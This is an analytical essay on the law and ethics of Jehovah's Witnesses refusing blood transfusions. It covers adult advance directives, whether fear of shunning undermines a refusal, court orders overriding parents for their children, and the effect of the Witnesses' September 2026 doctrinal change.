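A country may also require the refusal to take a particular form. Spain, for example, requires it in writing. A refusal does not have to be sensible to be valid, though a foolish one may lead a doctor to check the patient's capacity more carefully.

Courts differ on how much the patient has to know. The trial judge in *Malette* held that the right to refuse does not depend on understanding the risks. The Ontario Court of Appeal left that question open, since Malette refused for religious reasons and had stated on her card that she understood the implications. The Strasbourg judges required that the patient be conscious of what her decision implies.

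### When doctors are in doubt

The more time doctors have, the harder they must try to resolve a doubt about what a patient wants. At La Paz they could have asked the patient, who was awake. They could also have called the hospital in Soria about her records or had someone check the national register, which was open day and night. If a patient is unconscious and nobody can find out what she wants, doctors should treat her.

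Doctors have good reason to favor treatment when they don't know whether a patient refuses blood. A patient who is given blood by mistake can still complain about it, as Malette and Pindo Mulla did, while withholding blood by mistake may kill someone who wanted to live. A Witness who believes she will lose eternal life by accepting blood may not agree that withholding it is the worse mistake, but doctors in this position usually don't know whether the patient believes that either.

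European countries may decide for themselves how binding an advance directive is, even though its purpose is to remove doubt about a patient's wishes. Leif Lindholm, a Danish Witness who took a blood thinner, had a serious fall in 2014. Law & Religion UK's *Jehovah's Witnesses and the right to refuse medical treatment* (2024) reports that his daughter gave the hospital his directive and a power of attorney, but doctors transfused him while he was unconscious.

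Denmark's Supreme Court ruled that they had acted lawfully. According to CNE.news' *Danish court blood transfusion to unconscious Jehovah's Witness was legal*, Danish law required a patient to refuse blood on an informed basis and in connection with his current illness, which an unconscious man could not do. The European Court of Human Rights applied the *Pindo Mulla* criteria in *Lindholm and the Estate after Leif Lindholm v. Denmark* and found no violation. Malette's card would also have failed the Danish test, because she signed it before the crash. An unconscious patient's right to refuse therefore depends heavily on the country where she is treated.

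The change of September 2026 gives doctors a new reason to doubt older refusals. Malette and Pindo Mulla both cited the biblical command to abstain from blood, and Pindo Mulla's directive named the four components that Witnesses may now accept. If an unconscious Witness arrives with a similar card signed in 2024, her doctor has better grounds for doubt than Shulman had, because her religion has withdrawn the rule she was following. But some Witnesses will go on refusing red cells, and Robins treated the fact that Malette carried her card as evidence that she still meant it. The doctor should call the people named on the card. If nobody answers, the *Pindo Mulla* rule seems to favor giving her the red cells, though a court following *Malette* might disagree. A Witness who still wants to refuse them can avoid most of this uncertainty by signing and dating a new card.

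## Is the refusal the patient's own decision?

A Witness who refuses a transfusion against her doctor's advice may be following the advice of her religious leaders. Before 2026, the Governing Body decided which blood products members had to refuse. *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy* (Bock, 2012) lists the teachings that give the leaders this influence: that Christ appointed them, that nobody can understand the Bible without their interpretation, and that members who openly criticize them are disloyal to God.

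A patient can defer to Jehovah's Witness leaders by believing what they teach about God's will, or by obeying them whether she believes it or not. Either way, the refusal can still be her own decision, just as it is when a patient has an operation because her surgeon recommends it. Critics therefore have to show that something is wrong with how she came to defer. The ethicists Savulescu and Momeyer, in *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?* (1997), located the problem in her beliefs, while the neurologist Muramoto located it in the pressure on her.

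### Must the beliefs be rational?

Savulescu and Momeyer start from the ordinary duty to inform patients:

1. People direct their own lives better when they hold true beliefs about what they are choosing. A woman who swallows a sedative because she thinks it is an antacid has not chosen to be sedated.
2. Doctors should inform patients because information helps them form true beliefs.
3. Information does little for a patient who doesn't reason well about it.
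4. So if a patient's consent or refusal should rest on information, it should also rest on rational thinking.
5. The Witnesses' beliefs about blood are not rational.
6. A refusal based on those beliefs is therefore less autonomous than it looks, and doctors should help the patient think it through again.

The objection is to the beliefs behind the refusal. If accepting red cells really meant losing eternal life, refusing them would make good sense.

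Most of the dispute is about the fifth step. Savulescu and Momeyer complained that Witnesses read the Bible too literally and ignore evidence about its history. They also saw contradictions, because Christians drink wine as the blood of Jesus and Saint Paul taught believers to live by faith instead of being slaves to the law. Bock's replies to both points seem right. He says that Witnesses, like many Protestants, regard the wine as a symbol, and that Paul was arguing with people who wanted converts circumcised. He adds that, according to Acts, Paul himself helped deliver the instruction about blood.

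Bock is less convincing when he doubts that anything short of evidence from the afterlife, or from God, could change a Witness's mind. The belief that the Bible forbids transfusions of red cells is about a text, and people can argue about what a text means. The Governing Body itself gave up that belief in September 2026, after dissenting Witnesses had disputed it for decades.

Bock also argues that relying on an authority can be part of thinking for oneself. Nobody can check everything, and a person who refused to learn from experts would know very little. Someone who defers to an authority still thinks for herself if she understands why she trusts it and can resist others. An ordinary Witness could therefore reasonably defer to the leaders' scholars if those scholars had proved careful and trustworthy.

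However, if members risk expulsion for discussing their doubts with outsiders, as Muramoto reported, Bock thinks there is serious reason to question the rationality of both members and leaders. He points out that Witnesses have defended the doctrine in medical ethics journals, but articles defending the official position are little evidence of what a doubting member could safely say.

Bock would let competent patients act on their beliefs even if those beliefs were irrational. Most patients, religious or not, have never tested their beliefs against the best opposing arguments, so a standard strict enough to exclude Witnesses would exclude many other people. This is a strong objection to making rationality a legal condition of refusal, but a weaker one to Savulescu and Momeyer's position, because they wanted doctors to reason with Witnesses, not to transfuse them by force.

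English law already allows doctors to try to change a patient's mind. In the Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992), Lord Donaldson wrote that they may do so, although an adult may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". Persuasion may help when the patient has made a medical mistake, but surgeons have no special skill in interpreting the Book of Acts.

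### Can the threat of shunning make a refusal involuntary?

Muramoto argued, most fully in 2000, that a patient decides freely only if nobody else controls her decision, and that the Witnesses' leaders had the means to control it. His argument would apply even if the doctrine on blood were perfectly reasonable.

A Witness who accepted forbidden blood and did not repent could face a severe penalty, being shunned by other Witnesses. A 1988 *Watchtower* article compared expulsion with the execution of wrongdoers in ancient Israel, whose relatives could no longer speak to them once they were dead. The magazine also quoted an expelled woman, "Margaret", who said that losing all contact with her loved ones had "created a strong desire to repent".

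Many Witnesses grew up in the religion, and its leaders also limited members' exposure to opposing views. The leaders strongly discouraged higher education until 1992, and in 2000 they were still discouraging members from joining internet forums.

A patient also could not count on keeping a transfusion secret. In 1987 the leadership published a story about "Mary", a hospital worker who learned from confidential records that another Witness had had an abortion. The leadership encouraged workers like her to tell the elders. Muramoto also obtained an internal letter that told hospital visitors to "verify" that Witness patients had informed the staff of their refusal. One elder told Muramoto about a man with leukemia whom a visitor had seen receiving blood. The congregation expelled the man while he was still in the hospital. About six months later he begged in tears to return, and he died a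 few weeks after the elders readmitted him.

Muramoto concluded that this pressure could make members refuse blood they would otherwise accept. He was writing about a minority who disagreed with the policy, and he denied saying that all Witnesses refused out of fear. Elder (2000), himself a Witness, made the dissenters' case in *Why some Jehovah's Witnesses accept blood and conscientiously reject official Watchtower Society blood policy*.

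Two defenders of the policy, David Malyon and the Witnesses' lawyer Donald Ridley, answered that members join freely and know the rules. Ridley called it "patently absurd" to reject an organization's rules and expect to remain in good standing. He said that people who want to leave do so readily, that expulsion ends only spiritual ties, and that elders have no instructions to pry. He added that everyone is influenced by television and newspapers. Malyon stressed that the Witnesses never expel anyone who repents and that many expelled members come back.

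Ridley is right that a religious group may set conditions for membership, and a choice can be a person's own even if she would lose a great deal by choosing otherwise. His other replies are weaker. Newspapers don't cut readers off from their families. People raised as Witnesses and baptized as minors did not join in the way he describes. His claim about family ties also conflicts with the official instructions Muramoto quoted, which ended social contact with expelled relatives outside the household. Malyon's assurance doesn't help a patient who thinks she did nothing wrong by accepting blood, because she sees nothing to repent of.

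Muramoto's documents are good evidence of what the leaders taught. The individual stories he reports show that the penalties were real, but nobody knows how many patients refused blood because of them.

A doctor needs to know whether the patient would accept blood if nobody else found out. She does not have to decide whether a religion may expel people. Muramoto proposed telling every Witness who refuses life-saving blood that members disagree about the doctrine, and promising complete confidentiality. Ridley objected that secret transfusions would encourage hypocrisy and that God sees everything anyway. But a Witness who believes that can still refuse in private, so the offer does not limit her choice.

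The reform group AJWRB, which has promoted Muramoto's papers to clinicians, is a party to this dispute. In a brochure, AJWRB (2014) asked doctors to discuss the problems of the blood ban with each Witness patient, present the group's position and write to the Witnesses' headquarters urging reform. A doctor who followed that advice at the bedside could herself put pressure on a patient who depends on her for care.

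### A mother's influence: the case of T

In *Re T*, English judges had to decide how much influence on a patient is too much. The patient, T, was a woman of about 20 with a devout Witness mother and a father who rejected the religion. She had never joined it. In July 1992, when she was 34 weeks pregnant, she developed pneumonia after a car accident and went into the hospital in severe pain. The staff gave her pethidine, a narcotic.

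On the afternoon of 5 July, T was alone with her mother for a time. She then told a nurse, unprompted, that she didn't want a blood transfusion. Late that night she was alone with her mother again, in an ambulance to the maternity unit, and soon afterwards she repeated her refusal. She asked a doctor whether he could use other things, "like sugar solutions". He said that he could, although they carried oxygen less well, and that women seldom needed blood after a cesarean. T signed a refusal form that nobody had read or explained to her.

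T's baby was stillborn, and by the following night she was in intensive care. Her father and her boyfriend went to court. The trial judge, Ward, found that T had been competent and that her mother had influenced her, but not enough to destroy her will. He still allowed the transfusion, because T had not been thinking of an emergency in which she might die. The staff had led her to believe that she wouldn't need blood and that there were alternatives. Her father had no doubt that she would accept blood rather than die.

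The three appeal judges upheld the result. Donaldson and Butler-Sloss went further than Ward and said there was plenty of evidence that the mother's influence had invalidated the refusal.

Under Donaldson's test, other people may argue with a patient as forcefully as they like, provided that the final decision is hers. Doctors should consider whether she means what she says or is only saying it "for a quiet life, to satisfy someone else". This includes considering how tired, ill or drugged she is and who has been persuading her, since parents, spouses and religious advisers can be especially hard to resist. Butler-Sloss quoted a judge who had told a jury in 1868 that a person making a will "may be led but not driven". The third judge, Staughton, observed that every decision is made under some influence, such as the surgeon's. He considered influence undue if it made the patient depart from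 her own wishes to an extent the law would not accept, and he could suggest "no more precise test than that".

Staughton's version works best when there is evidence of what the patient wanted before anyone pressed her. T had told her antenatal clinic that she had no religion, and she was living with her boyfriend, which the Witnesses condemn. A lifelong devout Witness may have no wishes formed before her religion influenced her, so there may be nothing to compare with her refusal. The test is therefore much better at detecting pressure from a mother at the bedside than the effects of decades of religious teaching.

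Fear of shunning is harder to classify. A Witness who thinks God permits red cells, but refuses them to avoid losing her family, may be acting "to satisfy someone else". Or she may have decided that life without her family would not be worth living. T had never been a member, so the Witnesses could not expel her, and the judges did not have to consider this.

The judges considered whether the staff should have asked more questions. The hospital's lawyer argued that once a competent patient had signed a refusal, the staff had no duty to look into her faith or reasons. According to The Independent, Donaldson answered that a few questions might have shown "very clearly" that T was not a Witness.

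### Do the 2026 changes show that earlier refusals were not sincere?

Suppose a Witness refused red cells in 2025 and accepts them in 2027, after the Governing Body has changed the rule. Her first decision could still have been her own. She may have sincerely believed that God forbade red cells because the Governing Body taught it, and stopped believing it when the teaching changed. A patient who avoids a drug on her doctor's advice will also change her mind if the doctor withdraws the warning, and nobody would say that the doctor had coerced her.

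She may instead have wanted the red cells all along and refused them only to keep her family. Her medical records would look the same either way. The change of rule shows that her refusal depended on the leaders' ruling, but not whether she believed the leaders or feared them.

It is no easier to tell why a patient continues to refuse. She may have a firm conviction of her own, fear what her parents will say, or not have heard about the change.

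Evidence from before a rule changes is more useful, and Muramoto described some from a different dispute. Until 1995, Witness men had to refuse both military service and the civilian work that governments offered in its place. Thousands went to prison over about fifty years, before the leaders left the matter to conscience. While the rule was in force, branch offices in major countries wrote to the Governing Body that young men there generally did not understand the reason for it but were willing to go to prison to comply. Those letters are good evidence that men obeyed without understanding why, though they may have sincerely believed that God wanted them to obey. The closest equivalent for blood would be what patients told their doctors in confidence before September 2026.

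AJWRB has an interest in finding that past refusals were invalid, but it accepts that the changes do not prove this. It says many patients may have preferred to avoid transfusions whatever the rule was.

Patients should now face less pressure, since accepting red cells no longer puts a member's standing at risk. According to AJWRB, under new Witness guidance members also usually need not discuss their medical decisions with anyone except the health care agents they have named. Hospital Liaison Committees, Witnesses who help patients find doctors willing to treat them without blood, are to keep those decisions confidential. Muramoto asked for much the same privacy in 2000. But even without a rule, relatives who still think accepting red cells is sinful can show their disapproval.

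### Refusals signed under the old rule

Most Witnesses carry a signed and witnessed document refusing blood, according to NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde's hospital policy (2024). North Bristol NHS Trust explains that in Britain this is often a standard form that patients get from their local ministers. The review *Outcomes of cardiac surgery in Jehovah's Witness patients* describes cards that refuse whole blood, its main components and the patient's own stored blood. Of these, the religion now forbids only whole blood. A card signed in 2024 does not show whether the patient refused platelets out of personal conviction or because her religion then required it.

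Doctors who look up the Witnesses' position may also find the old rule. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Anaesthesia and peri-operative care for Jehovah's Witnesses and patients who refuse blood* describes Witnesses as refusing red cells, plasma and platelets. On 20 September 2026, two days after the change, AJWRB found that two pages for clinicians on the Witnesses' website still listed the main components as refused. The Witnesses have promised a new form and told members that, until it arrives, they can record their wishes in any legally valid document and ask their hospital to note them.

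If the patient is awake and competent, her doctor can ask her. AJWRB now advises clinicians to do this in private, without steering her toward either answer, which means relatives, elders and visitors should leave the room. If she says she is afraid of how her family or congregation will react, the doctor should find out whether she is refusing because of that fear. To explain that members may accept red cells, the doctor can now cite the Jehovah's Witnesses' own press release instead of critics' literature.

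Hospitals should ask patients whether they still want to refuse blood. *Refusal of a blood transfusion or blood products*, a 2025 leaflet from Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust, tells patients to inform staff immediately if they change their minds, but that is a lot to expect of a sick woman whose parents are sitting beside her bed.

An unconscious patient with an old card is a much harder case, and Donaldson's judgment in *Re T* supports both sides. He held that a refusal lapses if it rested on an assumption that turns out to be false. A Witness who signed because she understood that her religion forbade red cells arguably made such an assumption. But Donaldson's own example was a patient who wrongly assumed that an effective alternative to blood existed. He also ruled that doctors may not set aside a refusal by concluding that the patient would have changed her mind. A doctor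 who reasons that she would now consent because her religion allows it comes close to doing that.

AJWRB also says doctors should not disregard an old document just because the policy has changed. They should check its wording, date and legal status, and look for anything the patient has said since. Her health care agent should report what she wanted, not what the agent believes about blood. If real doubt remains and there is time, the doctors should get legal or ethical advice. A card that says only "my religion forbids this" leaves more doubt than one saying she would refuse red cells whatever her religion taught. If she told her sister in October 2026 that she had heard about the change and would still refuse, that is better evidence than either card.

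## When will a court overrule parents who refuse blood for their child?

A four-year-old has never had the capacity to decide about a transfusion, so his doctors can't rely on a card he signed earlier or wait for him to wake up and say what he wants. His parents normally decide for him, but judges in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland will authorize blood over their objection if he might otherwise die or suffer serious harm. Judges have disagreed much more about children whose lives are not in danger, and about treatments that are painful or may not work.

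### From street preaching to transfusions

The American rule comes from a child labor case. Sarah Prince, a Witness in Brockton, Massachusetts, had custody of her nine-year-old niece, Betty Simmons. On the evening of 18 December 1941, they stood near a street corner offering *The Watchtower* for five cents. State law barred girls under 18 from selling magazines in the street and punished adults who supplied the magazines or allowed the work. A school attendance officer who had warned Prince before gave her five minutes to leave. She told him that nobody could stop the child from preaching, then took Betty home.

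The US Supreme Court upheld Prince's convictions in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (Rutledge, 1944). Rutledge conceded that a state could not ban adults from doing the same thing. But a state may limit what parents do with their children, for example by requiring them to send the children to school, even when the parents' reasons are religious. Rutledge added that religious freedom does not include exposing a child to "ill health or death". In the opinion's best-known sentence, he wrote that parents may not make martyrs of their children before the children are legally old enough to make that choice themselves.

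Nobody in the case was ill, so Rutledge did not need these remarks to decide it. He wrote that the ruling did not extend beyond its facts, but later judges extended it to blood transfusions. Their inference seems fair. If a state may keep a girl off a street corner to protect her from harms as vague as "emotional excitement", it may surely stop her parents from letting her die.

The Illinois Supreme Court drew that inference in *People ex rel. Wallace v. Labrenz* (1952). Cheryl Labrenz was born in Chicago in April 1951 with a disease in which antibodies destroy red blood cells. Within a week, her red cell count had fallen to about 40 percent of normal. Two doctors testified that she would certainly die without a transfusion. A third said she had a slim chance of surviving, but probably with permanent brain damage. A judge appointed the court's chief probation officer as her guardian, the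 guardian consented, and Cheryl received blood the same day. She was soon much better, and the judge returned her to her parents.

Under Illinois law, the judge could overrule Cheryl's parents only if she was a neglected or dependent child, and they had done nothing wrong apart from refusing blood. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that neglect depends on the circumstances, and that parents who deliberately deprive a child of life are neglecting her, however well they care for her otherwise. The parents cited older cases in which judges had let families refuse dangerous operations. The court thought a transfusion was different because it was almost certain to work if given in time. One doctor had said it was no more hazardous than an aspirin. That understated the risk in 1951, when laboratories could not yet test blood for hepatitis, but the risk was still tiny compared with that of withholding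 blood.

Cheryl's mother, Rhoda, had testified that a transfusion would destroy the baby's chance of a future life, and that this future life mattered more than the present one. The judges did not doubt her sincerity, but they did not weigh this loss against the medical benefit. They probably could not have done so without ruling on whether her religion was true.

Going to court also takes time. *Child Neglect in the Exercise of Religious Freedom* (Larson, 1954) describes another Illinois baby, eight days old, who died before welfare officials could get legal custody and have him transfused.

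In Washington state, the Witnesses' governing corporation and individual members, some of them minors, sued on behalf of every Witness in the state to stop such orders altogether. Three federal judges ruled against them in *Jehovah's Witnesses in State of Wash. v. King County Hosp* (1967). The Supreme Court affirmed in *Jehovah's Witnesses in the State of Washington v. King County Hospital* (1968), which is the highest American authority for transfusing children against their parents' wishes. The decision is a single sentence that gives no reasons and cites *Prince*, a case about selling magazines. Justices Douglas and Harlan wanted to hear arguments first.

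The Supreme Court of Canada gave much longer reasons in *B.(R.) v. Children's Aid Society of Metropolitan Toronto* (1995). Sheena B. was born prematurely in 1983. When she was about a month old, her hemoglobin fell so low that her doctors thought she might need blood to survive. A family court judge made her a ward of the Children's Aid Society for 72 hours, then for another 21 days. Doctors transfused her during eye surgery.

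All the judges upheld the orders, but they disagreed about why. Justice La Forest and several colleagues held that the orders did limit the parents' religious freedom, but that protecting the child justified the limit. Justices Iacobucci and Major thought that a parent's religious freedom never included practices that threatened a child's life, so the orders needed no justification. Sheena would have received blood on either view, but La Forest's view gives judges a reason to examine the evidence closely in each case, because the state has to justify every override.

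### Three children in Scotland

Within about two weeks in 2026, Scottish health boards, the public bodies that run hospitals, asked the Court of Session in Edinburgh for permission to treat three children whose parents had refused consent. The judge, Lord Braid, granted all three requests and explained why in *Opinion of Lord Braid* (2026), which identifies the children only by letters.

Child A was a 13-year-old boy with an aggressive brain cancer and severe autism, which left him unable to make the decision himself. His Witness parents wavered about radiotherapy and chemotherapy but firmly refused blood. Without treatment the cancer would probably kill him, and the treatment was likely to make him anemic enough to need transfusions.

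Child B was three. He needed surgery to clear a blockage that kept his right kidney from draining, and he also had sickle cell disease, which makes anesthesia and surgery more dangerous. His parents, also Witnesses, refused all blood products. His doctors tried hard to avoid a transfusion. They raised his hemoglobin to 10.7 grams per deciliter with drugs, including erythropoietin, and planned the surgery so that he would not need a second anesthetic. His hemoglobin had fallen below 6 during two earlier illnesses, and he had recovered from both without a transfusion. The doctors thought he was very unlikely to need blood during the operation, but they worried more about a sickle cell crisis afterwards.

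Child C's case was about tetanus treatment, not blood. A family dog had bitten the ten-year-old and broken her wrist. She had never had a tetanus vaccine, and her parents, who preferred natural remedies, refused two injections against the disease.

In each case Braid appointed a *curator ad litem*, who investigates the case on the child's behalf and reports to the judge. The curators supported treatment for all three children but questioned what the health boards had asked for. Largely because of their reports, the orders for A and B were narrower than the original requests. C's curator asked the child's doctor why the health board wanted two further vaccine doses in the following months. The doctor said they were for long-term protection and "not technically related to this acute episode". The health board then dropped its request for them.

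The parents of A and B refused consent but did not oppose the orders in court. Braid saw a hint that they expected him to agree to the treatment so that their sons would not die. C's parents opposed the order and disputed the medical evidence, arguing that the dog had not been near manure, where tetanus bacteria thrive, and that C might have developed natural immunity.

Braid asked how likely C was to develop tetanus without the injections and how badly it would harm her. Nobody could quantify the likelihood, but he found on the evidence that it was more than negligible. Tetanus kills about one in ten patients even with medical care. He held that a small risk can justify an order if the harm would be serious enough, and he authorized both injections.

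### Who decides, and what the parents keep

Doctors give evidence in these cases, and a judge decides. In Scotland, the judge's permission has the same legal effect as a parent's consent, and Braid described the court as acting like "a third parent". Without consent or a substitute for it, a doctor has no more right to transfuse the child than David Shulman had to transfuse Georgette Malette.

The judge usually agrees with the doctors, which raises the question of how much the hearing adds. In *Temple Street -v- D. & Anor*, Hogan (2011) described a hearing he held at his house near Dublin shortly before one in the morning, while snow blocked many roads. A three-month-old boy with a severe lung infection was becoming dangerously anemic. Hogan put the hospital's intensive care director under oath and asked whether there was any alternative to a transfusion. The doctor said there was none and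 that the baby needed blood within hours. The parents, who also attended, praised the hospital, explained that they could not consent, and seemed resigned to losing.

This hearing was much better than the one Rosa Pindo Mulla got in Madrid, where the duty judge relied on an inaccurate fax and nobody told the patient. But the parents had no lawyer and nobody from the Witnesses' Hospital Liaison Committee could attend, so no one could challenge the doctor's evidence. When there is more time, the committee can raise alternatives. In a case described by Stowe Family Law (2019), one of its representatives asked doctors to consider treating a boy without blood. The health board replied that nothing available would work as well for him, and the judge authorized the transfusion.

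Irish judges still hear these applications. *Baby given blood transfusion despite mother's objections on religious grounds* (Irish Times, 2026) describes a June case in which the High Court was told that religious views deserve the "utmost respect" but cannot prevent life-saving treatment. The baby was recovering well after the transfusion.

In the United States, a child protection agency often applies for the court order. In one case described in Bioethics Today, social workers in San Diego obtained emergency orders for the same girl twice, when she was 12 and when she was 15.

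A court that overrules the parents usually takes only the decision about blood out of their hands. Hogan's order covered only that illness and did not permit the hospital to transfuse the boy in future. Braid rejected a scholar's suggestion that health boards should ask for child protection orders instead. Such an order can authorize a medical assessment only if it also removes the child from home, and he saw no sense in taking children from loving parents to get consent for a medical procedure. He also did not need to find the parents neglectful, as the Illinois judges had to do before they could help Cheryl Labrenz.

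Parents also keep the right to object. *Child can be given blood, judge rules*, in The Irish Times, describes a mother who came to court with two members of the liaison committee. One of them said on her behalf that she was very happy with her child's care but objected to a transfusion. Most parents only have to let the doctors go ahead, but Braid ordered C's parents to bring her to the hospital for the injections. Even so, he did not require them to change their minds about tetanus.

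### How bad must the parents' choice be?

Parents make many choices that are not quite the best for their children, and few people think a judge should overrule every such choice. Philosophers and doctors have proposed several standards for deciding when a judge should intervene.

Under the best interests standard, which English judges use, the judge chooses the option that is best for the child overall. In 2017 the parents of Charlie Gard, a baby with a fatal genetic disease, argued that a court should interfere only to prevent significant harm, and the Court of Appeal disagreed. Taken literally, the standard would let judges overrule parents about diet, schools or bedtimes whenever an expert had a slightly better idea. The philosopher Loretta Kopelman, who defends the standard, replies that it requires a reasonable choice, not an ideal one. This reading is sensible, but it leaves open how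 far below the ideal a reasonable choice can be.

The American pediatrician Douglas Diekema proposed a harm threshold in 2004. Under this standard, the state may overrule parents only when their choice exposes the child to serious and preventable harm. He turned it into eight conditions:

1. The refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.
2. The harm is imminent, so someone has to act now.
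3. The child needs the refused treatment to avoid the harm.
4. The treatment has been shown to work.
5. The treatment does not itself carry a significant risk of serious harm, and its balance of benefits and burdens is much better than that of the parents' choice.
6. No other option would prevent the harm and be more acceptable to the parents.
7. The state could intervene in the same way in all similar cases.
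8. Most parents would agree that the intervention was reasonable.

The pediatrician and philosopher Lainie Friedman Ross argues for "constrained parental autonomy," under which parents may balance a child's interests against those of siblings and the family as a whole, as long as the child's basic needs are met. Parents could therefore turn down a slightly better treatment in a distant city because moving there would be hard on their other children, but they could not let one child die to spare the others trouble.

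Lynn Gillam, an ethicist in Melbourne, describes a zone of parental discretion, within which parents may make choices that are worse than the doctors' recommendation but still good enough. She also considers how overruling the parents would affect the child. This matters most for long treatments such as chemotherapy, when a child needs his parents' help for months, and less for a transfusion, which takes a few hours.

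All four standards favor a transfusion for a child who is bleeding to death, because blood works quickly and carries little risk. The choice of standard matters when the danger is smaller or the treatment is riskier or less effective.

Judges sometimes mix the standards. The official test in Scots law is the child's best interests, but Braid also held that the court may intervene "only in urgent situations" and may not impose whatever doctors think best. In effect, he used something like a harm threshold to decide whether to intervene, and then the child's interests to decide which injections to order. The further vaccine doses might well have been good for C, but they did not address an urgent danger.

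The Irish constitution, as Hogan applied it, allowed the state to take the parents' place only in exceptional cases where they had failed in their duty. He judged failure by society's secular standards, so sincere and loving parents could still fail. In 2001 Ireland's Supreme Court had refused to order a heel-prick test that screens babies for rare but treatable diseases. The test was almost certainly in the baby's interests, but he was very unlikely to have any of the diseases.

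### Surgery that would not save a life

Two American cases, both decided on appeal in 1972, show how much the outcome depends on the standard the court applies. Ricky Green of Pennsylvania was 15 when his case began. Polio had left his spine so curved that he could sit but not stand or walk, and doctors feared that he would become bedridden without surgery. His mother, a Witness, agreed to the operation but not to blood. In *In re Green*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the state could not override a parent's religious objection when the child's life was not in immediate danger. It sent the case back so that a judge could ask Ricky what he wanted.

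Kevin Sampson of New York was also 15. A disease had covered the right side of his face and neck with a large, disfiguring growth, and he had been out of school since he was nine. His mother, like Ricky's, would accept surgery but not blood. The operation was dangerous and could not cure him, and his doctors thought it would be safer to wait until he was older, when he would have more blood to lose. The trial judge in *In re Sampson* ordered the operation anyway to give Kevin a chance at a normal life, and New York's highest court agreed.

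The best interests standard probably favors surgery for Ricky. It is harder to apply to Kevin, because the judge had to weigh more years of isolation against a safer operation later. Diekema's conditions would nearly reverse both decisions. A life in bed is a serious harm, so the state could have intervened for Ricky if waiting until adulthood would have made the surgery less effective. Kevin's isolation was serious too, but the surgery was risky, offered only a partial improvement, and could wait.

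For Ross, the cases depend on whether walking and going to school are basic needs. Even if they are, as many people would say, that doesn't show that Kevin needed this operation at 15, since teachers could have come to him. Under Gillam's approach, it also matters what it would be like for either boy to go through major surgery that his mother opposed.

The Pennsylvania rule is clear, but it protects children too little. If Cheryl Labrenz's doctors had all been sure she would survive with severe brain damage, a court following *Green* would have had no clear basis for ordering blood, because her life would not have been in danger. The Illinois judges treated permanent mental impairment as a sufficient reason by itself. Braid's phrase "death of, or serious harm to, the child" also covers it.

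### A painful treatment with poor odds

In *Newmark v. Williams* (1991), the judges let parents refuse treatment for their son even though he would almost certainly die without it. Colin Newmark was three and had Burkitt's lymphoma, a fast-growing cancer. His parents were Christian Scientists, whose church teaches healing through prayer. A cancer specialist wanted to give him intensive chemotherapy, which she thought had a 40 percent chance of success. Without it, she expected him to die within six to eight months.

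The Delaware Supreme Court weighed Colin's interests and sided with his parents, and he died soon afterwards. Chemotherapy would probably have failed, and it would have been painful, might have caused lasting damage and could itself have killed him. The state would also have had to take a very sick child from his parents to treat him.

The decision is harder to defend than *Labrenz*. Colin's 40 percent chance of survival with treatment was poor compared with the near certainty of a transfusion, but without treatment he had almost no chance. A judge using the best interests standard could easily have thought that the chance to grow up was worth some terrible months. Diekema's harm threshold fits the decision better. The danger was grave and imminent, but it is doubtful that the treatment was effective or safe enough to meet his fourth and fifth conditions. Doctors in rich countries now cure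 about nine in ten children with this cancer, so a judge today would probably order the treatment under any of the four standards.

Colin's case also shows why transfusion cases are usually easy for judges. A transfusion can keep a child alive through treatment that might cure the cancer. If parents accept chemotherapy and refuse only the transfusions that make it survivable, the judge doesn't have to decide whether months of suffering are worthwhile, because the parents have already decided that they are.

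### A 1 percent chance of needing blood

Child B's doctors wanted permission for a transfusion that he would probably never need. To see when such a request is reasonable, suppose a four-year-old needs a kidney operation that carries a 1 percent chance of severe bleeding. Half the children who bleed that badly will die without red cells, but all will survive if given red cells. His parents agree to the operation but refuse blood.

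Before the operation, refusing blood adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to his risk of death, or one chance in 200. His parents might say this is too small to count as a significant risk of serious harm, and that the harm isn't imminent because he isn't bleeding. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 such children under three rules.

| Rule | Children transfused | Deaths from bleeding | Transfusions per life saved |
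|---|---|---|---|
| No blood in any circumstances | 0 | 5 | – |
| Blood only if severe bleeding occurs | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Blood for every child before surgery | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |

A judge who ordered blood for every child would override 1,000 families to save five lives. A conditional order would save the same five lives but give blood to only ten children. It takes effect only when a child is bleeding and has a one in two risk of dying without blood, so the harm is by then both serious and imminent. The other 990 children have their operations without a transfusion, as their parents wanted.

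A conditional order takes away the parents' power to refuse blood, but they lose much less than they would if every child received it. The order may also help them if the surgeon will not operate without blood in reserve, because it lets the child have an operation his parents want.

The condition has to be strict. Doctors used to transfuse many patients who did not need it, and if an order allowed blood whenever a doctor thought it advisable, 50 of the 1,000 children might receive it instead of ten. That would still save five lives, but it would override 40 more families without saving anyone else. Child A's health board asked for permission to transfuse only when the doctor in charge considered it necessary to avoid serious harm, including death. The doctor still has to decide whether the condition set by the judge is met.

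If a child suddenly starts bleeding to death and there is no time to reach a judge, doctors in Britain may transfuse without a court order. Almost every operation carries some chance of bleeding, so it makes sense to rely on this emergency rule when the chance is as small as one in 100,000. When doctors see a real possibility of needing blood, it is better to go to court beforehand, while the parents have time to find a lawyer and suggest alternatives. The Irish Examiner's *Hospital can give blood transfusion to baby, High Court rules* reports that a Dublin maternity hospital got permission in advance to transfuse a premature girl weighing less than a kilogram if she needed it.

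### What remains of these disputes after September 2026

Braid published his opinion on 20 August 2026. Four weeks later, the Witnesses' leaders let each member decide, as a matter of conscience, whether to accept the main components of blood. Some parents like those of A and B will presumably now accept these components for their children, so those children's doctors will have no reason to go to court.

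Other Witness parents will go on refusing blood for their children. A judge should treat their refusal as before, because the court's power to protect a child never depended on what the Witnesses taught. Two Witness parents may also disagree now that each has to follow their own conscience. Braid wrote that a case in which one parent consents and the other refuses is in substance no different from the cases he was deciding. The Witnesses still forbid whole blood, which some hospitals use for newborns having heart surgery.

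Doctors can also ask more of parents than they could before. At the hearing in Hogan's house, even the hospital's lawyer agreed that asking the couple to compromise their beliefs would be unreasonable. Some Witness parents seem to have been content to refuse and let a judge decide. A doctor can now ask them, preferably in private, whether their own consciences really require them to refuse platelets. Some may still prefer to leave the decision to a judge, since a parent who consents has to live with that choice.

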